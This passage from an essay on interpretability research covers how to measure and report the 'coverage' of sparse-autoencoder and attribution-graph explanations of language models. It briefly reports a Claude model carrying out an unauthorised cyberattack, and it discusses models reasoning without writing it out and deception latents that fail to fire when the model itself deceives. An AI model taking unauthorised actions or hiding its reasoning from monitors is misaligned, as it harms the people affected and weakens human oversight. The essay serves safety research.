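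Experiments on the original model check a graph more directly. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each latent in turn and measured the effect on later ones. The graph's influence values correlated with these effects (Spearman 0.72), which is good evidence that the links are mostly real. However, the method of intervention makes some of this agreement almost automatic, because the direct effect of one latent on another follows from the fixed weights.

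Longer chains are less reliable. In another test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and the corrected replacement model, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged increasingly in later layers.

### Satisfying insight on a quarter of prompts

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the share is hard to quantify precisely. This is one of the few published estimates of how much of a commercial language model's behaviour can be explained.

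In one of their successes, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the latents for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step. The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route is only part of the explanation.

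The researchers chose the prompts, which were mostly short and on subjects that interested them, and judged which insights were satisfying, so their estimate of a quarter can't be read as a quarter of Claude's behaviour. They say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A random sample of users' prompts could give a very different figure, especially since many real conversations run to thousands of tokens.

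It can also be unclear why a study did not find a mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues examined rhyming poems written by Claude 3.5 Haiku and found latents for a planned rhyme in about half of them. In the other half, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or it may have planned it using something the transcoder did not capture. A coverage study would have to count those poems as unexplained unless another experiment showed that the model had not planned.

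Low coverage matters most when researchers look for a problem and don't find one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism. If it does, the method has a 25% chance of revealing it, and the method never gives a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the mechanism exists is still

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) = 7.7%

With a method that reveals 90% of such mechanisms, it would fall to 1.1%. Lindsey and colleagues similarly write that if their own method finds no problems, this should only slightly reduce the suspicion that a model is dangerous.

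Anthropic does not seem to have published a newer estimate of this kind. In the December 2026 update on the team's priorities, Lindsey describes work on more specific questions, such as what a model was "thinking" when it carried out an unauthorised cyberattack. For this work, the natural set of prompts is the known incidents, and a natural score is the share whose cause the team can establish and confirm by experiment. Lindsey also notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models get better at this, their written reasoning will explain less of what they do, and researchers will have to get more of the explanation from activations.

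### High coverage of one chosen behaviour

Coverage can be much higher when researchers study one narrow behaviour. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) define a behaviour as a set of images on which a model does the same thing, such as correctly labelling ships. They then look for short lists of concepts that explain the label on each image.

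Each concept is represented as a direction in the model's activations and tested by erasing that direction. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of concepts that is enough to keep the label when all the others are erased. For some images of ships, "harbour" alone was enough. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of concepts whose erasure changes the label.

Maximum Coverage@K is the number of images in the behaviour that K explanations can account for. If I(e) is the set of images that explanation e accounts for, it can be written as

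Coverage@K = maximum of |I(e₁) ∪ I(e₂) ∪ … ∪ I(e_K)| over all choices of K explanations

Suppose there are 100 images of ships. "Harbour" explains 60 of them, "bay" explains 50 and "open sea" explains 25. Coverage@1 is 60. "Harbour" and "bay" share 40 images, so together they explain only 70. "Harbour" and "open sea" share none, so together they give a Coverage@2 of 85. Coverage increases only when an added explanation accounts for new images, whereas an average score would count the overlapping images twice.

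Canizales and colleagues found that a few short explanations covered a large majority of the images in each behaviour. The explanations also applied to new images on which the model behaved the same way. These are encouraging results for small image classifiers, but they concern behaviours that the researchers selected. To find the coverage of a whole model, we would have to weight each behaviour b by its share p_b of all the model's outputs:

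coverage of the model = Σ p_b c_b

where c_b is the coverage of behaviour b. If correctly labelled ships make up 10% of a classifier's outputs, explaining 90% of them covers 9% of the model's behaviour. A classifier with ten labels has few enough behaviours for someone to study them all. Nobody has a complete list of behaviours for a language model, let alone the share of its outputs that each one makes up.

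Selecting images by the model's output causes another problem. The ship set contains only images that the model labelled as ships, so it cannot show how often "harbour" is present in images with other labels. An explanation can therefore have high coverage of a behaviour and still predict poorly when the behaviour will occur.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

A stricter test is to use the interpretation to predict what the model will do on an input before running it. These predictions need to be compared with a baseline, because a simpler method that ignores the model's mechanisms may predict just as well.

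Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, propose a competition of this kind. They take difficult maths problems that a language model has solved and turn each one into a template, for example by letting the side lengths of a triangle vary. They generate new versions from the template and check whether the model still gets them right. Entrants receive the original problem, the model and the type of change, and must predict whether the correct answer was robust or whether the model will fail on most of the new versions.

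Štefánik and colleagues tested two simple methods on a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A linear classifier that reads the model's activations at the end of the problem was right 58% of the time (reported range ±7.5 percentage points). A method based on the model's confidence while writing out its reasoning was right 69% of the time (±10 points). Both results are uncertain, but they suggest that a detailed interpretation will have to do better than a simple measure of confidence to be worth the effort.

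The final test will run 30 unpublished problems on at least eight models, giving about 240 cases. If the cases were independent, an accuracy of 69% would have a margin of error of about six points. The true margin will be wider because every model gets the same 30 problems. A high score would not prove that anyone understands the model, since a classifier can find a reliable warning sign without explaining why the model fails.

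Explanations that hold on one set of prompts can fail on another in ways that are easy to miss. Munigety tested the latents for names in GPT-2 small with unfamiliar names, different content words and reworded sentences. The latents' firing patterns could stay the same even when their effects on the model's answer became much weaker. The most important attention head kept almost all of its effect on the reworded sentences, so the explanation based on heads applied to more of the model's behaviour.

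### Models built to be interpretable

Another way to raise coverage is to train a model from the start so that its outputs depend on named concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They automatically labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts, and trained the model to represent those concepts just before it produces an output.

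At that point, the model's internal vector is the sum of a part made of named concepts, a part for unnamed concepts, and a residual that neither captures. The output score for a token y can therefore be split exactly. In simplified form, it is

score(y) = Σᵢ cᵢ (kᵢ · W_y) + u · W_y + r · W_y

where cᵢ is the strength of named concept i, kᵢ is its direction, u is the unnamed part, r is the residual and W_y is the output direction for token y. An attribution graph has error nodes because a transcoder only approximates the model it explains. Here the concepts are part of the model, so the terms always add up to its actual output score.

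Madsen and colleagues trained models over a thousandfold range of compute and found that the share of the prediction that goes through concepts rather than the residual rose with compute. Anyone reporting this share has to specify whether it includes unnamed concepts. For example, if a token's score of 10 comes from named concepts (5), unnamed concepts (3) and the residual (2), 80% of it goes through concepts but only 50% goes through named concepts.

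Contributions can also be negative, which makes a percentage harder to interpret. Suppose the named concepts contribute 9, the unnamed ones −4 and the residual 5, which again adds up to 10. The named concepts account for 90% of this total. If we ignore the signs, the contributions add up to 18, and the named concepts account for only half.

The loss in performance seems modest. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of similar-sized open models on average across standard tests, although those models used between 2 and 16 times as much training compute. In the scaling experiments, the concept part added a small overhead that stayed constant as model size increased. This is good evidence that models of this size can be both useful and easier to interpret, but it doesn't help explain existing models trained in the usual way.

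The named concepts are also fairly coarse, since even the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, with hundreds of times as many live latents, missed many of the model's concepts. Much of a text's specific content probably has to go into the unnamed part or the residual.

Even if every output score came entirely from named concepts, most of the model's computation would remain unexplained. The concepts sit between the main network and the output, so the exact split of each score covers only the final step. It can show that a concept such as contract law raised the score of the word "liability", but not how the earlier layers computed that contract law was relevant. A researcher would still have to trace the computation through those layers, using attribution graphs or a similar method.

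## How to report coverage

Researchers who have measured coverage at each of these steps need to publish the results in a form readers can check. Eight short entries are enough, and researchers will already have most of the numbers.

### A report for an invented SAE

Suppose an SAE has 10,000 latents. Over 100 million tokens, 1,000 latents never fire and another 1,500 fire fewer than 200 times, which the researchers consider too few for a fair test. They score a random sample of 500 from the other 7,500, and 400 pass (80%). They estimate that 6,000 latents are explained, or 60% of the SAE's latents.

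| Entry | What the researchers write | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Units and exclusions | 10,000 latents from one layer and one seed: 1,000 dead, 1,500 too rare, 7,500 scorable | Reading 80% of the scorable latents as 80% of the SAE |
| Score, judge and texts | Detection on 50 activating passages of all strengths and 50 silent ones; source of the text; names and versions of the explainer and scorer | Comparing scores from different tests |
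| Distribution | Quantiles at 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9: 0.61, 0.78, 0.86, 0.92, 0.96; 20% of scores below the line of 0.75 | Overlooking a badly explained group behind a good mean |
| Random baseline | 5% of 500 latents from a frozen-encoder SAE reach 0.75 | Crediting training with passes that a partly random SAE also gets |
| Weighted coverage | Explained latents carry 55% of total activation | Assuming that 60% of latents do 60% of the work |
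| Reconstruction | FVE of 0.80; loss of 2.00 normally, 2.05 with the reconstruction, 2.50 with the layer set to zero | Forgetting the activity that no latent captures |
| Replacement test | Loss of 2.30 with activations predicted from the explanations | Treating an explanation as a full substitute for its latent |
| Sampling error | 95% interval of 57% to 62% for the share of all latents explained | Taking a small difference between two SAEs as real |

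The researchers set the threshold at 0.75 because only 5% of baseline latents reach it. Correcting for those 5% lowers the estimate from 60% to 59% of all latents. The 55% estimate would have a wider interval than the 60% estimate, because a few very active latents can dominate the total.

Multiplying the weighted coverage by the FVE gives the share of the layer's variance that runs through explained latents:

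0.55 × 0.80 = 0.44

This assumes that the latents' contributions don't overlap and that each latent's share of the reconstructed variance equals its share of the activation. Neither is exactly true. When two latents with similar directions fire together, they share part of the variance, which can't be assigned to either one alone. Variance also grows with the square of the activation, so strongly active latents have a larger share of the variance than of the activation.

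The researchers could check the 44% directly by holding every unexplained latent at its average activation and measuring FVE again. They would first have to score all 7,500 latents, since scoring a sample doesn't show which of the remaining latents pass.

The three percentages suit different questions.

| Question | Figure to use |
|---|---|
| How often does the explainer succeed when a latent has enough examples? | 80% |
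| How likely is a latent picked at random from the whole SAE to have an explanation that passed? | 60% |
| How much of the layer's variance runs through latents with passing explanations? | About 44% |

The 80% figure is the one to use for choosing between two explainers, and the 60% figure is for browsing a published list of latents. A claim to understand the layer has to be based on the 44% figure, and even that is an overestimate because it treats every passing explanation as complete. In the replacement test, the explanations recover 40% of the loss, while the latents' true activations recover 90%. None of these figures covers other layers or measures how much of the model's behaviour anyone can explain.

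### Choices that move the figures

Two SAEs with the same number of dead latents can have different published death rates, because papers define "dead" differently. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports the dead share at several thresholds, one of which counts a latent as dead if it fires less than once in 1,000 inputs. By that standard, a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of tokens in Bricken and colleagues' data, would barely count as alive. Simon and colleagues count a latent as dead only if it never fires on 100,000 held-out examples. They also plot the dead share against the number of examples and show that it levels off at about 100,000. A plot like this lets readers judge whether the sample was large enough.

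The pass rule needs to be just as explicit. Liu and colleagues report DAFI's input score as the harmonic mean of the two rates in its input test, but a latent passes only if each rate is at least 0.8. A latent with rates of 0.95 and 0.70 would score 0.81 and still fail. A reader who applied a cutoff of 0.8 to the published scores would count that latent as explained.

Scores for individual latents can also change a great deal when researchers repeat the test. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same latents repeatedly while changing the source of the text, the passages drawn from it, the explainer or the wording of the explanation. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation:

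ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance between repeats on the same latent)

When they drew new passages from the same source, the ICC for detection was 0.18 on Pythia 160M and 0.07 on Apertus-8B, a larger open model. For simulation, fuzzing and purity, the ICC ranged from −0.08 to 0.35. They regard anything below 0.5 as poor. A low ICC can mean that the latents are much alike. But except under fuzzing, the ten highest-scoring latents on one draw also overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as expected by chance.

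This instability changes measured coverage by widening the histogram of scores. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and latents pass if they score 0.70 or above. About 75% pass. With an ICC of 0.18, removing the noise would reduce the standard deviation to 0.064, and about 94% would pass. If the mean were 0.60 instead, the noise would raise the pass rate from about 6% to 25%.

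Researchers can reduce the problem by averaging each latent's score over K independent draws, which raises the reliability to

K × ICC / (1 + (K − 1) × ICC)

Five draws would raise an ICC from 0.18 to 0.52, and fourteen would raise it to 0.75. Van der Ben and colleagues used one scorer, one layer per model and at most 267 latents per condition, so other studies will find different values. Longer tests would probably be more stable too. A team can measure how stable its own scores are by repeating the test on a few hundred latents.

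### What studies publish now

OpenAI set a good precedent in 2023 by releasing an explanation and a score for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Anyone could then plot the distribution of scores, choose a different cutoff or check the highest-scoring explanations, and later studies did.

Paulo and colleagues released explanations for SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, along with the Delphi software. Their paper gives the share of latents that fired too rarely to score. It also shows the distribution of scores next to the distribution for random explanations, both from a test set of just over 500 latents. To compute weighted coverage, a reader would still have to collect the latents' activations.

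*SAEBench* is the usual choice for comparing SAEs. To score explanations, it has GPT-4o-mini explain 1,000 latents chosen at random from those that aren't dead, then predict which of 14 passages activate each one. It reports the average accuracy, and gives loss recovered and sparsity separately. Readers can use the average to compare two SAEs, but can't tell from it how many latents have good explanations.

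The mean also needs a baseline. When Chanin ran the test on 200 latents, a trained SAE scored 0.79 and an SAE with random weights and the same sparsity scored 0.69. A judge that always answered "no" would score 0.71, since ten of the 14 passages are random text. Shuffling the trained SAE's decoder directions among its latents left the score at 0.79, because the test depends only on when latents fire. The shuffled SAE would be useless for reconstructing activations, so a paper that reports a good explanation score should also report a reconstruction figure.

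Some recent papers report less than this. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a mean interpretability score over 100 latents, drawn only from those that passed filters for activation strength and number of contexts. GPT-4o describes each latent from the passages that activate it most strongly and then rates it, without predicting anything about new text. The team checked the ratings against human ones, but agreement with people who look at a latent's strongest passages doesn't show that the description fits the rest of its activity.

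*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) comes closer to a coverage report by giving the share of latents that reach a stated threshold, 50% accuracy at predicting the tokens on which a latent fires. Among 1,000 latents from each of three SAE designs for Qwen3-8B, the shares were 20.1%, 21.3% and 19.2%. The 95% interval for the first is roughly 18% to 23%, so the three designs are indistinguishable on this measure, which is also the paper's conclusion. At another layer, with less training and a different rating scale, the share for one design was 40%, so the share means little unless the test is reported with it.

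Van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum checklist for explanation scores: the text source, how the researchers chose the passages, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. Their list is for comparing scores between papers, and a coverage claim also needs the exclusions, the distribution, a random baseline and the figures for activation and reconstruction. The exclusions can be large. On Apertus-8B, van der Ben and colleagues lost 51% of otherwise testable latents by requiring ten activating passages for each.

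### Whether full reports cost too much

Cost is a weak excuse for omitting most of these entries. At the prices Paulo and colleagues estimated, a detection test costs about $0.006 per latent. Scoring 500 latents and 500 baseline latents over fourteen draws would cost about $80, and a larger SAE would not need a larger sample. Scoring all 7,500 latents once would cost $44. *DECODE* (2026) scored each of the 16,384 latents in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B nine times, applying three tests to each of three explanations.

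Other entries are expensive. A random baseline requires training another SAE, which is practical at the size Korznikov and colleagues used but would cost far more with tens of millions of latents. A replacement test on 10,000 tokens would need 100 million predictions for the invented SAE, which would cost $3,000 to $6,000 at the price per prediction that Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023. That cost grows with the number of latents. Rare latents also need more text. If a latent fires once in 100 million tokens, collecting 200 firings takes about 20 billion tokens.

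A team can report coverage without running every test. If it can't run a replacement test, it can write "not tested", and if it can't collect enough examples of rare latents, it can report how many it left unscored. Readers then know what the coverage figure leaves out.

### Whether one number is needed to compare methods

SAE developers have to choose between designs that often differ only slightly, and they can't do that by comparing eight entries by eye. A mean score is a reasonable tool for this. It uses every latent's score, whereas the share of latents above a threshold ignores how far each score is from the threshold. The mean also varies much less than the scores of individual latents. Chanin ran the SAEBench test five times on one SAE with different random seeds, and the mean had a standard deviation of only 0.004. Chanin estimates that the mean scores of two SAEs, each tested once,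 have to differ by at least 0.016 for the gap to be reliable.

That threshold accounts for noise in the test but not in training. When Chanin trained four versions of one SAE design with three seeds each, the differences in explanation score between versions were not clearly larger than those between seeds. The result can also depend on the choice of test. Van der Ben and colleagues found that one SAE design scored almost half a standard deviation lower than another on simulation, while the two were level on fuzzing.

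The SAE with the best explanation score is not necessarily the most useful one. Wang and colleagues found that explanation scores and steering ability had a rank correlation of 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token, but −0.22 among those with about 520. Each group had only 15 SAEs, and the negative correlation could be due to chance, but it doesn't support using the explanation score to choose among the denser SAEs. The SAEBench team concluded that combining the benchmark's measures into one score would require arbitrary weights.

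Developers can reasonably rank SAEs by one number if they pick it in advance for a particular purpose and hold the rest of the test fixed. They can still publish the other entries, and they should call the number coverage only if it is a share of all the units.

### Whether coverage is the right aim

A more basic objection is that making a model safer doesn't require explaining most of it. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish ambitious interpretability, which works towards complete mechanistic understanding, from pragmatic interpretability, which develops safety interventions and tests them on proxy tasks. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both shifted towards the pragmatic kind. A team that wants to know why a model took one unauthorised action may need to explain only a handful of latents, and explaining thousands more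 would take effort away from that question.

This argument is right for positive findings. If removing a latent reliably stops a harmful behaviour, the result holds even if nobody can explain the rest of the SAE. The team needs evidence about that latent's effects, and a coverage figure would add almost nothing.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose a dangerous behaviour depends on a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens. In the invented SAE, that latent would fire about ten times in the researchers' sample, making it one of the 1,500 that were too rare to score. A search through the explained latents would miss it, and a headline figure of 80% would make the search look more thorough than it was. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

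Supporters of the pragmatic approach can reply that coverage is a poor measure of how well a search works. They could instead train models with known problems and count how many the method finds. If it found 15 of 20, the 95% interval for its detection rate would be 53% to 89%. The detection rate is more informative than unit coverage for anyone looking for similar problems, because it depends on the whole search, including the people who read the explanations. However, researchers can plant only the kinds of problems they have thought of, and planted problems may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training.

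Reporting coverage of a chosen list is a useful compromise. Simon and colleagues took 187 biological concepts from a protein database and counted how many had at least one latent that identified them with an F1 above 0.7. A safety team could do the same with a list of behaviours it worries about, ignoring unrelated latents. It would then know which of those behaviours its SAE could help to detect. However, a latent that recognises deception in a text might not fire when the model itself is deceptive.

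The evidence a team should report therefore depends on what it claims. If it says it found a specific problem, causal evidence is enough. If it says it looked for certain problems and found none, it should give a detection rate for each kind. If it says a model has no serious problems of any kind, it also needs coverage figures, because a detection rate for known problems is weak evidence about unknown ones. In the hypothetical SAE, 56% of the layer's variance lies outside the explained latents, and a problem nobody has thought of could be there.
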